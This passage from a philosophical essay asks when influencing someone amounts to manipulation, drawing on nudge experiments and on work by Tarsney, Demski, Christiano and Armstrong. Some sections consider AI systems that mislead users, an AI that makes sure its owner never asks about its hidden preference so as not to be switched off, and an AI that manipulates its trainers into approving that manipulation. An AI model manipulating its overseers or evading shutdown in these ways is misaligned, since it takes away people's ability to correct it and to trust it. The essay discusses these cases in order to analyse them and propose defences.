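This view suggests a practical test, which is whether a message would still work if the sender said why they had chosen it. If an influence works only because the receiver is unaware of it, telling the receiver about it should stop it.

The teacher easily passes this test. A pupil who learns that the teacher chose the tied stones example because it would be convincing may look harder for a mistake in the argument, but the argument has none.

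The effect of the surgeon disclosing her reason depends on what the reason is. "I'm giving you the survival rate because you look terrified, and most people do come through this" would probably still comfort the patient. "I'm giving you the survival rate because more people agree to the operation when I put it that way" would probably make the patient ask what the other way was. If the surgeon chose the figure out of habit, she has little to disclose, but she could still mention that the wording affects what patients decide.

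The used-car seller would have to say, "I've mentioned only the good things because you wouldn't buy the car if I told you the rest." The trusting buyer would then ask about the rest. The wary buyer would learn nothing, because he had already assumed this. So the same list fails the test with the trusting buyer and passes with the wary one, which fits the idea that the seller has hidden something only from the trusting buyer.

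Failing the test does not prove manipulation. People sometimes resist because they feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance. A teenager whose parent says "I'm telling you about head injuries because I want you to wear a helmet" may leave the helmet at home, though the facts about head injuries are still just as good a reason to wear it. Compliments also tend to be less effective when the speaker explains their purpose. It therefore matters whether the explanation gives the receiver a good reason to respond differently, as the seller's does and the parent's does not.

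A commenter on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* applied much the same idea, suggesting that Petrov's butler should tell him how breakfast will affect his decision. Unlike Armstrong's indifferent butler, this one could take the effect into account when choosing what to serve. Once he knew, Petrov might order eggs or ask a colleague to check his reasoning. The commenter claimed only that telling him would make the butler less manipulative. That caution is reasonable because, if Petrov still ate the porridge, knowing about its effect would not by itself remove it.

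### Predicting the effect of candour

If the prediction claim is right, the butler's explanation is also manipulation, because the butler can predict its effect too. If the butler must explain why it chose porridge, it must also give its reason for offering that explanation. It would have to add "I'm telling you this because I expect you to ask for eggs", then say why it had added that, and so on without end.

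Announcements can themselves influence people. Michaelsen (2024) writes in *Transparency and nudging*, a review of experiments on nudging, that telling people about a nudge may turn it into a "double nudge". In one of the studies reviewed, by Paunov and colleagues, the announcement alone affected behaviour slightly more than the nudge did.

A dishonest sender can exploit this. Suppose the used-car seller points out a scratch on the door so that the buyer will conclude he is hiding nothing and not ask about the gearbox. Disclosure is therefore not enough to clear a sender of manipulation.

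Under this test, the seller is still manipulating the buyer, because saying "I mentioned the scratch so that you wouldn't ask about the gearbox" would ruin the trick. The test doesn't require an endless series of announcements. Influence is hidden only if the receiver doesn't know something about the sender's choice that would change the response, and after a step or two there is usually nothing like that left to disclose. Once Petrov knows what porridge does to him and what the butler hopes he will order, he gains nothing by hearing that the butler expected this news to affect him. A sender can even cover every step at once by saying, "I choose everything I tell you, including this, because I think it will get you to sign." A client who hears that and signs anyway may be unwise, but the sender isn't relying on a further secret.

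The regress thus shows that senders can't always clear themselves of manipulation by adding a disclosure, but it doesn't refute the test. It also gives little support to the prediction claim, because Petrov can know everything relevant even if the butler foresees exactly what he will do with that knowledge.

### Vouching and planting evidence

Knowing why someone chose their words can also change how strong their words are as evidence. If a detective finds a fingerprint on a glass and then learns that someone left it there for the police to find, it no longer shows what it seemed to. Speakers choose nearly all their words for others to hear, so it may seem strange that we ever believe them.

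The philosopher Richard Moran addresses this puzzle in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that if we regarded what people say merely as evidence, then once we recognised that they had said it on purpose, we would need to explain why it was better than "doctored evidence". His solution is that telling people something, such as that a bridge is closed, means taking responsibility for its truth and asking them to rely on your word, rather than giving them evidence.

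*Understanding that We're Getting Told*, Petroff's response to Moran, describes how Moran uses the film *Blow-Up* to illustrate the difference between evidence and telling. In the film, a photographer discovers that one of his pictures apparently shows a corpse in the bushes. The photograph is evidence of a corpse whatever he meant to photograph. If he had drawn a sketch instead, it would give his friends a reason to believe in the corpse only because of what he believed and intended when he drew it. Telling is like the sketch in that it gives the hearer a reason for belief because the hearer recognises what the speaker intends, whereas a planted fingerprint works only as long as nobody recognises the intention behind it.

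Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, draws a similar line between telling people something and merely influencing their evidence. When I tell you something, I take on some of the responsibility for any trouble that believing it causes you, whereas you remain responsible for the belief I want you to form if I only influence your evidence.

This helps to explain why it can be acceptable to aim at a particular belief. A surgeon who says "I think you should have this operation" wants the patient to believe her, and the patient knows it. Her recommendation is still acceptable because she openly takes responsibility for that judgement. If she instead says "90% survive" because it makes the operation seem safer than "10% die" would, she vouches for the number but not for the extra reassurance, which she meant to give but could not comfortably state.

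Pavel, who truthfully told Trofim that he was going to Pinsk, is an odder case. He appears to ask for Trofim's trust but is counting on not getting it. He is really giving Trofim evidence, the fact that he said "Pinsk", which he expects Trofim to misread.

Vouching is a limited safeguard. The used-car seller can honestly vouch for the tyres, the mileage and the service without claiming that the car has no serious faults. A buyer can sometimes address this by asking, "Is there anything else I'd want to know?" The seller must then lie, admit the faults or visibly dodge the question.

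Petroff also argues that Moran separates telling from evidence too sharply, because hearers need evidence to work out whether someone is vouching for anything. If Mary comes in covered in snow and says it is a beautiful day, Bill concludes from the snow that she is joking. A sender can plant this kind of evidence too. The seller might lower his voice and glance at the manager's office, so that a sales pitch sounds like something told in confidence.

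### Experiments on announced nudges

Experiments can partly answer whether an influence still works once people are told about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudging techniques "typically work best in the dark", and a 2011 House of Lords report raised the concern that telling people about each nudge might make nudges less effective. Researchers have mostly tested this with defaults, the options that take effect unless people choose something else.

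Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors how to treat someone who is dying and too ill to say what they want. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.) People were randomly given a form with the boxes already ticked either for prolonging life or for relieving discomfort. Half learned about these defaults before filling in the form, and half only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The figures below are the percentages who chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

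| | Comfort default | Prolong default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without eliminating it. Among people warned before choosing, the effect was statistically significant for the average across treatments and for dialysis, but not for any of the other four treatments individually. When asked more generally whether they preferred a longer life or less suffering, over three quarters of people chose less suffering whichever default they had, which left little room for the default to change the result.

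People also learned from the warning that other participants had the opposite default, which stopped them from taking the ticked boxes as a recommendation. But with defaults set both ways, nobody in the experiment was trying to get a particular answer, so the study is better evidence about hidden influences than about hidden motives.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, came closer to testing motives. In one of their experiments, 817 people imagined renting a flat from a landlord who offered energy-saving extras, either included unless the tenant removed them or left out unless the tenant added them. The landlord said he wanted tenants to take the extras, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. He explained how the default would affect their choice to some people before they chose and to others afterwards. People took an average of 11.2 extras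 when these were included and 5.5 when they were not, and explaining the default's effect in advance made no detectable difference. They took slightly fewer from the landlord who wanted the tax break, but they still took more from him when the extras were included by default.

The results were similar when people made real choices. Steffel and her co-authors offered 210 people at a university free hot chocolate, with or without whipped cream by default. When a sign explained the purpose of the default, 90% had cream if it was the default and 2% if it was not. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. Pooling their other early experiments, they estimated the effect of defaults at 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without. Both effects are very large, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

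Other researchers have mostly found the same. Hendrik Bruns and co-authors tested defaults for charitable donations in the laboratory in 2018, with 210 to 333 people in each main comparison. Announcing the default did not significantly change what people gave or make them feel more manipulated. Among the studies of defaults with real stakes that Michaelsen reviewed, only one, by Gråd and colleagues, found that disclosure weakened the nudge. In that study, 62% of people gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity without disclosure, and 50% did with it.

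*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that announced nudges changed behaviour more than unannounced ones. This difference disappeared when the analysis included only studies that also had a group with no nudge. Without such a group, it is hard to know whether an announcement leaves the nudge's effect unchanged or weakens it while also influencing people directly. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The findings do not show how patients would respond to a surgeon who explained her choice of figures.

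### Why an effect can survive disclosure

Defaults pass the test in these experiments, but that doesn't show they are innocent, because an influence can still work after it is disclosed for different reasons. The story of the tied stones still works because it is a good argument, whereas defaults, according to Steffel and colleagues, still work because people don't know how to counter them. People think first of reasons to keep what they already have, and hearing about this tendency doesn't supply the reasons to switch that they failed to think of. The researchers compare such effects to visual illusions, which look the same after someone has explained them.

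Their later experiments support this explanation. The default had less effect when they asked people to say why they would prefer one option or the other. So people could partly correct for its influence, but they needed a way to do so as well as a warning.

Some disclosures also fail to inform. Michaelsen notes that in several studies, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what the announcement said. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option on their own, and not quite 60% did when the researchers pointed it out. Many people in the "informed" group may therefore remain uninformed, which would help explain why they choose much as the others do.

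Some kinds of influence still work when the person knows about them, because they never depended on being hidden. If you tell someone that you intend to nag them for a month, they may give in before you start.

The test therefore works better if we also ask why a message still works after the explanation. The receiver may have considered the explanation and found no reason to change, or may be unable to resist the message's effect. The surgeon could say which figure she chose and why, give the other one, and ask the patient to describe the risk in her own words. The patient may still find that "90% survive" makes her calmer than it should, which might annoy her or please her, and no further announcement will change that effect.

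## The view that it depends on what the receiver would accept on reflection

After learning exactly why "90% survive" calmed her down, one patient might be glad that it did, while another might feel that the surgeon had managed her feelings. Some writers think this kind of difference decides whether a message is manipulative. They compare the receiver's actual response with a baseline, a belief or choice that the receiver could accept as their own, and call the message manipulative if it moves the receiver away from that baseline.

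Anyone who holds such a view must reject the prediction claim, because a sender may be able to predict with near certainty that a message will bring the receiver closer to the baseline. The sender's purpose and any secrecy matter only indirectly. Whether a message is manipulative on this view depends almost entirely on where the baseline lies, and writers disagree widely about that.

### What the receiver would have wanted if the sender had done nothing

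The simplest baseline is what the receiver would have wanted if the sender had not intervened. Max Harms used this baseline in 2024, while trying to define an AI that helps people and accepts their corrections. As *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* explains, he offered it only as a stopgap. He did not know how to separate good advice from manipulation, so he penalised both.

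His formula gives a manipulation score to each way the AI could behave:

*manipulation* = (1 + *d*) / *s* − 1

Here *s* is the similarity between the values the person is likely to end up with and those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. It is 1 if the two are the same and falls towards 0 as they diverge. *d* is how much power the person loses, where having power means roughly that their actions make the world fit their values. An AI that changes nothing scores 0. One that takes away no power but lowers *s* to 0.8 scores 0.25, whether it does so by teaching the person philosophy or by making them fonder of gambling. Harms himself complained that his measure would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy, and he has since called the whole formalism critically flawed.

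The formula does not help with the surgeon, the teacher or the seller, because none of them needs to change anyone's values. The patient already wanted to live and the buyer already wanted a reliable car, so even the seller scores 0. If we apply the same baseline to beliefs and choices instead, all three senders fail. Left alone, the pupil would still think that heavy stones fall faster, the patient would be guessing at the risk, and the buyer would have walked past the car. A complete and honest list of the car's faults would also have changed what the buyer did. Byrnes's original objection was that plain facts can have such effects.

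Doing nothing is also a bad baseline when other people are trying to influence the person. Suppose a swindler phones a widow every evening and will eventually convince her that generosity to him is all that matters. If her AI assistant did nothing, those would become her values, so an assistant that blocks the calls would count as the manipulator. Harms accepted this when a reader raised the general problem, and added that such an AI might even manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them. He suggested asking instead what would happen if the AI froze for one minute. The baseline would then be roughly what the widow values now, and the assistant could block the calls if she asked it to.

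Another reader proposed that when someone asks for philosophy lessons, the AI should be allowed about as much influence as such lessons normally have, since the person should expect to change their mind about a few things. Harms liked this but worried that the AI might use this influence badly, for instance by making a deal with a propagandist. The used-car seller illustrates the same weakness, since his list has an ordinary amount of influence on the buyer.

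### What the receiver would conclude with enough time and information

A more promising baseline is what the receiver would eventually work out alone, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. On this view, influence is counsel if it pushes people towards those conclusions and manipulation if it pushes them away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has doubts. Someone with infinite time might go mad, and it is unclear how many people would arrive at true beliefs even if they stayed sane.

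Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, describes a baseline that could be measured. People are in "semi-ideal conditions" for a question or choice if they have seen all the relevant information available and have had enough time to think, given how hard it is. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move their behaviour further from what they would endorse in them.

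The conditions are only semi-ideal because people have limited time and only publicly available information, and they may learn nothing from it or reason badly about it. Tarsney chose these limits because nobody knows what a perfectly rational version of someone would think, so a regulator who used that standard could easily substitute their own opinions. He also asks what people would endorse for themselves as they actually are. For example, someone who knows nothing about boilers should probably ring an engineer before buying one, even though they would not need to if they had already read everything about boilers.

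For similar reasons, Tarsney does not use truth as the baseline. An AI that aimed only to make people's beliefs accurate might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people would reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Anna did much the same when she left out facts about fetal development because she thought they would mislead Bob. Tarsney's baseline is what Bob would endorse after seeing the omitted facts and reflecting on them, whether or not Anna would approve of his reasoning. If the facts would still have swayed him, she has led him away from what he would have endorsed. On this view, Bob has the complaint that Breakey thought he had, which the accounts based on bad reasons and misplaced feelings could not easily explain.

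On Tarsney's definition, the surgeon's statement can deceive one patient but not another. Suppose two patients would each put the risk of dying at 10% in semi-ideal conditions, and hearing "90% survive" leaves both feeling that it is about 5%. The first patient had feared a risk of 30%, so the statement brings her much closer to 10% and does not deceive her. The second had put the risk at 12%, so she is deceived, because her estimate goes from two points too high to five points too low. The statement manipulates her only if it gets her to make a choice that she would regard as worse in semi-ideal conditions, so it does not manipulate her if she would have consented anyway.

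The teacher passes this test easily, because a pupil who had read the physics books and thought about them would agree about the stones. But a teacher who appeals to the pupil's vanity, by saying that clever children believe all stones fall equally fast, also passes, since that too moves the pupil towards the right belief. Tarsney accepts that he judges outcomes and not processes. He points out that people often bypass their own reasoning harmlessly, for example by taking the word of someone trustworthy. This is a fair point about trust, but it does not help much with vanity, because the pupil might endorse the belief on reflection and still be embarrassed about how she came to hold it.

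The seller manipulates the trusting buyer if she would not have bought the car after seeing all the available information. But Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, such as what anyone can find on the internet. If only the seller knows about the noise that the gearbox makes on cold mornings, the buyer would not learn of it even in semi-ideal conditions, so hiding it may not count as manipulation under the definition. Tarsney designed the definition for statements by AI systems. To handle used cars, it needs to add whatever the sender knows to the information that the receiver sees, which would be an easy change.

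Tarsney left intentions out of his definition partly because people disagree about whether AI systems have any, and partly because a persuasive system can do harm without them. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions include simple and relatively harmless cases but miss what people mean by strategic deception. Berger's own definition requires the deceiver to cause a belief it takes to be false, and to do so because it wants the other party to hold that belief. To avoid arguments about machine minds, Berger counts anything that guides behaviour the way beliefs and desires do, so even a thermostat has very simple versions of both.

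Berger criticizes Tarsney's definition of deception, but the definition of manipulation omits the same things. A hospital choosing which leaflet to print has good reason to use Tarsney's approach, because a misleading leaflet is bad for patients regardless of who wrote it or why. A disciplinary panel deciding whether to blame the surgeon would need an approach more like Berger's.

### Catching a message that pulls the wrong way

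Tarsney describes a way to measure whether an AI misleads people. Researchers would record what people believe at first, what they believe after reading the AI's output, and what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as the researchers can manage. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, so he proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add context to them. He expects these systems to have an advantage, because people who see the relevant information tend to move towards what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions without much help, and anyone trying to mislead them must work against this tendency. That advantage may not be enough, since a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice.

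Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion that a manipulator who drafts a hundred messages and picks the one most likely to mislead someone must be able to tell which one that is, so an equally capable defender could tell too. Suppose an assistant tries to act on the judgement its owner would reach after ideal deliberation, but can see only the judgement she actually reaches. If it has the same knowledge as the manipulator, it can correct for the message's effect, as people do with bathroom scales they know read two kilos too heavy.

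Another participant asked about a manipulator who imitates an ordinary conversation about philosophy. The manipulator thinks of several remarks that an honest friend might make and always picks the one that brings the listener closest to a chosen conclusion. Christiano replied that a defender would eventually notice that the errors all favoured the same conclusion. But he recognised that honest reflection might also lead steadily to that conclusion. The defender never hears the remarks that the manipulator rejected.

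Christiano also admitted that nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and thought it was probably something people do together. If so, the baseline already includes other people's arguments. To describe it, we would have to say which of those arguments should be allowed to influence the receiver, but we were supposed to use the baseline to decide that.

### The grateful convert

A successful cult leaves its members glad that they joined. Some would still be glad if they saw all the relevant information and had plenty of time to think, because the cult has changed how they interpret it. If the receiver's later approval were enough to rule out manipulation, the most thorough manipulators would not count as manipulators. Byrnes therefore says that the judgement should come beforehand, since a brainwashed person is by definition happy about the brainwashing in hindsight. For Tarsney's definition,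 this means asking what the recruit would have endorsed if she had had the information and the time before the cult reached her.

However, beforehand is not always the best time to ask. A man who despises his neighbours may not want to become fond of them, but a friend who invites him to dinner with them is not brainwashing him.

An alternative is to consult several possible future versions of the person. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes an appendix on avoiding subtle manipulation. According to a reader of Byrnes's post, who was not sure of having fully understood the appendix, the idea is roughly that an AI should act only if the person's possible future selves like the action on the whole. These include the self that the action would produce and the selves that other actions would have produced. Each can question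 an AI that answers honestly, and the person can disregard any selves whose judgment has gone badly wrong.

Suppose an assistant could spend a month encouraging a man to learn to cook, leave him alone, or talk him into gambling. Each row below shows how one of his future selves would rate the three options out of ten.

| | Cooking | Leaving him alone | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self who learned to cook | 8 | 5 | 1 |
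| The self left alone | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| The self who gambles | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 4.3 | 4 |

If the assistant asked each self to rate only the option that would produce it, gambling would win with ten out of ten, but cooking wins when all three selves rate every option.

The result depends on which options are on the list. If the assistant has three different ways of talking the man into gambling, three of his five future selves will be gamblers. The average for gambling then rises to 6.4 and the average for cooking falls to 4.8. The reader who summarised the proposal raised this kind of difficulty, noting that the proposal needs a reasonable way to weight the possible actions and combine the verdicts. It seems sensible not to count three pitches for the same casino three times, but a rule against doing so would need a test for when two influences are the same.

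### Trusting one's future opinions

People can trust how they will form an opinion without knowing what the opinion will be. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski builds an account of good influence on this kind of trust. He says that Alice endorses Bob's opinions if she expects that she would adopt them once she learned what they were. She can endorse his opinions on some subjects and not others.

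The same relation can hold between a person now and the same person later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that it always should, in what he called the reflection principle:

P_now(*X* | P_later(*X*) = *p*) = *p*

Supposing that I will later give *X* probability *p*, I should give it probability *p* now. Suppose a gardener will read a new weather forecast tomorrow. If she learned today that it would leave her 80% confident of rain on Saturday, she should already be 80% confident, because she will know more tomorrow than she does now.

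Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of the levels of confidence she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that the forecast will leave her 80% confident of rain and a 25% chance that it will leave her 20% confident, she should now be 65% confident, since 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65.

The principle fails when people expect their judgement to be impaired. A guest on his way to a party knows that by midnight he may be drunk and 95% sure that he can drive home safely. If he supposes now that he will be that sure, he might put the chance that he could drive safely at only 5%. In symbols, P_now(*safe* | P_later(*safe*) = 0.95) = 0.05. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Forgetting is another exception. As Demski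 says, nobody should defer to their opinion a year from now about what they had for lunch yesterday. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) keeps the principle for learning and other improvements, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

Being manipulated is much like being drunk in this respect. Suppose the used-car seller's list leaves most people 95% sure that a car is sound, but only 60% of the cars he describes this way are sound. A buyer who knew this as she walked to the showroom would not endorse the opinion she was about to form. She would endorse it if she were going to hear instead from an independent mechanic whose verdicts were usually right.

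Demski calls a way of changing one's opinion "legitimate" if it deserves this trust. In a reply to Byrnes, he compared manipulation to heroin. Many people who avoid heroin know that they would enjoy it and want more, but they do not regard taking it as a legitimate way to acquire a desire.

On this view, the teacher's ability to predict what the pupil will believe is harmless. A pupil who knows how such lessons work can trust the lesson even while still convinced that heavy stones fall faster. If the teacher told the pupil that by lunchtime she would think all stones fall equally fast, she would have a reason to doubt her belief straight away.

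If patients were told before the appointment that hearing only the survival figure would leave them calmer than hearing both figures, some would insist on both. Others, who know how badly they panic, might trust their calmer judgement more and choose the survival figure alone. This seems a strength of the view, because the surgeon could give the two groups different explanations and respect them equally.

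The trusting buyer is a harder case for this view. She also endorses the seller's influence, because she thinks he will give her a fair summary. Her endorsement is a mistake, so it cannot be what makes an influence acceptable. Demski allows for this by distinguishing endorsement, which is a person's estimate of what deserves trust, from legitimacy, which is what actually deserves it. He does not expect a simple theory of legitimacy, but he lists many possible signs of it, including valid reasoning, surviving attempts at disproof, having no agenda, and the absence of an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion.

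The distinction matters most for a sender who tries hard to win people's endorsement. Demski warns against building an AI that learns to predict what people will endorse and then searches for what they would endorse most. Suppose a bank lets callers into their accounts if they sound honest. This may work with ordinary callers, but if a gang auditions ten thousand actors for the most honest voice, the winner will probably sound more honest than any real customer. Demski expects the option people endorse most to similarly exploit weaknesses in how they decide what to trust. He suggests at least choosing more or less at random among options people would endorse fairly strongly, instead of taking the top one.

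A related danger is that an AI may trust its own future opinions too much. Suppose it accepts in advance whatever its trainers will later teach it. If they were going to tell it to shut down, it would already be preparing to. But if it could manipulate them into teaching it that the manipulation was fine, it would accept that too. Demski would have the AI trust only feedback that it expects to get legitimately, so that it could learn nothing from approval it had manipulated people into giving.

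### When the order of the arguments decides the answer

Reflection may have more than one possible result. Suppose a woman is deciding whether her father should move into a care home. If she first reads about old people who fall at home, she sees everything afterwards as a question of safety and decides that he should move. If she first reads about loneliness in care homes, she decides that he should stay at home. In both cases she reads the same material, takes as long as she likes and sincerely endorses her decision.

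This hardly matters for the tied stones, because the contradiction holds whenever the pupil encounters it. It matters more for decisions about how to live, where people have several aims and no settled way of trading them off. A commenter on Demski's post thought human values were generally like this, and that the same person could reach conflicting conclusions from slightly different starting points. The commenter added that people's ideas of legitimate reasoning also conflict, so appealing to legitimacy does not remove the problem.

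If we could rerun the woman's deliberation a hundred times with the material in random orders, she might choose the care home in sixty of them. One response is to accept both decisions as baselines. Then a social worker who wants the father to move can pick an order that leads her to choose the care home and truthfully say that she has reached a conclusion she would endorse on reflection. The other response is to treat the 60% chance as the baseline. Then the social worker pulls her away from it by making one decision certain, but so does a colleague who knows the effects of each order just as well and simply hands over the articles in the order they were published.

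Most people would object to the first social worker and not to the colleague. They had different reasons for the order they chose, but comparing each order with a baseline won't reveal that difference if both fix the woman's decision equally firmly. So when reflection could lead to more than one result, this view needs to be combined with the view that purpose matters.

Another reader of Byrnes's post proposed combining many possible lines of reflection, so that the order in which a person happens to consider things doesn't alone decide what they really want. Someone would still have to choose which lines count, and the reader suggested that the person's own values should determine this.

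### Defining manipulation without knowing what people value

Stuart Armstrong, who told the story of Petrov's breakfast, has also argued that nobody can usefully define manipulation without drawing on human values. Suppose a well-meaning AI wants to explain something important to a person less intelligent than itself. It will simplify by leaving out details, some of them arguably relevant, and stressing the points that help the person understand. A clever manipulator does all this too. Requiring the AI to tell the truth, or even the whole truth, does not distinguish explanation from manipulation, because a manipulator can still choose the order in which it presents the facts. The only difference Armstrong finds is whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. He thinks this is very hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for it would be aiming to produce a particular state of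 mind, which is part of what people dislike about manipulation.

One reader answered that teachers seem to measure understanding perfectly well. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination. He argued that in practice, people who understand more also tend to become more individualistic and less respectful of tradition. He generally welcomes these changes but can see why people with other values would not. The reader thought this confused facts with preferences, since wanting something to be true does not make it so. Someone else pointed out that nobody has time to learn every truth, so people's values influence which truths they learn.

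The reader is right about narrow questions of fact. A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands falling stones without knowing anything about the pupil's religion or politics. Armstrong's argument is stronger for choices. Many heart patients would not care that a replacement valve was made from pig tissue, but some would have religious reasons to refuse it. Tarsney's definition requires the patient to have seen all the relevant information, and nobody can say whether the valve's origin is relevant without knowing something about the patient's values.

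This is less damaging than it sounds, because the surgeon can ask. Tarsney and Demski both try to take their standards from people themselves, so they don't need to claim that their accounts are free of values. Armstrong's own conclusion is also fairly moderate. When a reader suggested that a rough model of someone's values might be enough to rule out the worst influences, he agreed that a definition probably needs some human values but not all of them. The person whose question prompted his argument thought it ruled out only simple definitions, and that a complicated one might still exist. Another comment described a case in which accurate information improves someone's picture of the world but still leads them to a worse choice, so better understanding may not rule out manipulation.

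Armstrong denies there is a sharp boundary between manipulation and explanation, but he thinks explanation clearly differs from extreme manipulation. He would therefore ban particular practices, and give AI systems values close to ours so that they have less reason to manipulate us. Banning particular practices works for people too. Hospitals don't need to agree on what manipulation is before they can forbid surgeons to hide the death rate from a patient who asks.

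### Leaving it to human judgement

One reader of Byrnes's post accepted that there is no exact line between manipulating and helping, but thought that people could draw it well enough. They could tell an AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases. For example, the AI might admit that it likes pink ponies and has been describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and its owner could tell it to carry on or to stop. The reader expected this to lead to a future that people would like a great deal, though not to the best possible one.

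Another reader said he would switch such an AI off. He thought an AI that really wanted ponies would therefore make sure that he never asked about them, or that someone more easily pleased did the asking. He was also unwilling to rely on his judgment at the time of what counted as manipulation, because by then the AI might have spent months changing his mind.

Byrnes has a similar worry about whole societies. An AI that learned from human judgement which influences are acceptable could gradually shift that judgement while classifying everything it did as helpful advice. Demski's approach addresses this in principle, because judgements the AI had shifted by illegitimate means would no longer count, but in practice the AI would have to identify those means as illegitimate.

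People who have not been subject to an influence are in a better position to judge it. A patient can ask for a second opinion from a surgeon who has never met the first. A hospital can show its leaflets to people who are not facing an operation and ask which one they would want if they were. Their answers would be useful evidence about which leaflet misleads, though they would not define what counts as misleading. They would be much weaker evidence if the hospital had spent the previous ten years teaching the public to prefer leaflets that mention only survival.

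## The view that most manipulation is harmless, or that the wrong lies elsewhere

Most of the accounts so far treat "manipulation" as a criticism and are meant to identify who deserves it. One could instead accept much of the prediction claim but deny that it shows anyone has done wrong. If the teacher and the surgeon both manipulate people, perhaps manipulation is often fine.

### Crickets and dogs

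Biologists have used the word "manipulation" this way for decades. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals evolve because they get other animals to do things that benefit the signaller, and that we should not think of them mainly as a way of sharing information. A male cricket cannot drag a female to his burrow, for example, but he can sing, and she walks there.

In 1984, Krebs and Dawkins added the receiver's side, arguing that animals benefit from predicting what others will do. They called this mind-reading. A dog draws back its lips before it bites, so a rival that notices the bared teeth can escape in time. But once rivals reliably run from bared teeth, a dog can drive them off without biting. By learning to predict the dog, rivals have become predictable too, and therefore easy to steer. Rivals that can tell a bluff from a real threat then do better, and each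 side keeps adapting to the other.

If "manipulation" is used in this biological sense, any sender who picks a message for its predictable effect is manipulating the receiver, more or less by definition. But nobody concludes that a male cricket has wronged the female who follows his song, and she may be better off for finding him. The biological account explains why signals exist, whether the receiver gains or loses. We would need a further premise about what people owe each other to conclude that a pupil has a complaint against a teacher who steered them.

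### Operating a person like a machine

Shlomo Cohen, who argued that the makers of the blue pills manipulated their customers without deceiving them, has since developed a general theory on which most manipulation is innocent. Unlike the biologists, he wants to capture what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation". *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) describes a morning full of manipulation, in which someone sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency, tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will show she is "truly a grown up", and gives a grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side.

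Cohen thinks attempts to define manipulation fail because manipulation can occur without the features they require. Suppose Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, and Gabby doesn't mind whether she gets A or D. Daphne gives her good arguments for B, then for moving to C, and finally for moving to D. Gabby never reasons badly and ends up with something she was happy to have, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. Someone can also manipulate with a valid proof, by showing it to a person who won't be able to follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so.

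Causing a mistake is not always manipulation either. A passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows it does, but he is in a bad mood and says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Smith has lied, but Cohen doesn't think Smith has manipulated anyone, because Smith gave no thought to how the passer-by's mind works.

Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that we see influence as manipulation when it seems like operating a machine. Most influence mixes argument with other things, and we usually see nothing unusual in that, but as the mixture gradually changes, we begin at some point to see manipulation. This helps explain the appeal of the claim that informing someone is manipulation if you can predict their response, since someone who knows exactly what each message will do can look like a person choosing buttons on a vending machine. But people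 can also predict that an old friend will help if asked, without seeing themselves as operating the friend.

Cohen lists ten features that make this picture more apt. None is necessary, but the more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. The scores below show how far each feature is present in the three test cases, where 1 means clearly present, ½ partly present and 0 absent. In this version, the surgeon gives only the survival rate because she wants the patient to agree to an operation she thinks best. The seller is dealing with the trusting buyer.

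| Feature | Surgeon | Teacher | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intending to work the person like a mechanism | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Intending it strongly | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Getting into the person's head | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Exploiting a psychological weakness | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Lack of openness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An unwanted effect on the person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Acting for one's own sake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
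| Making the person a pawn in a larger plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence that is unexpected in the setting | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 6½ |

These scores are rough, but the order seems right. The seller's total would fall to about 3½ with the wary buyer, who allows for what the seller leaves out. The ability to predict someone's response mainly affects the third row, so a sender with only that ability from the list would score about 1 out of 10. On Cohen's theory, the prediction claim is therefore mistaken, because prediction is only one feature of manipulation.

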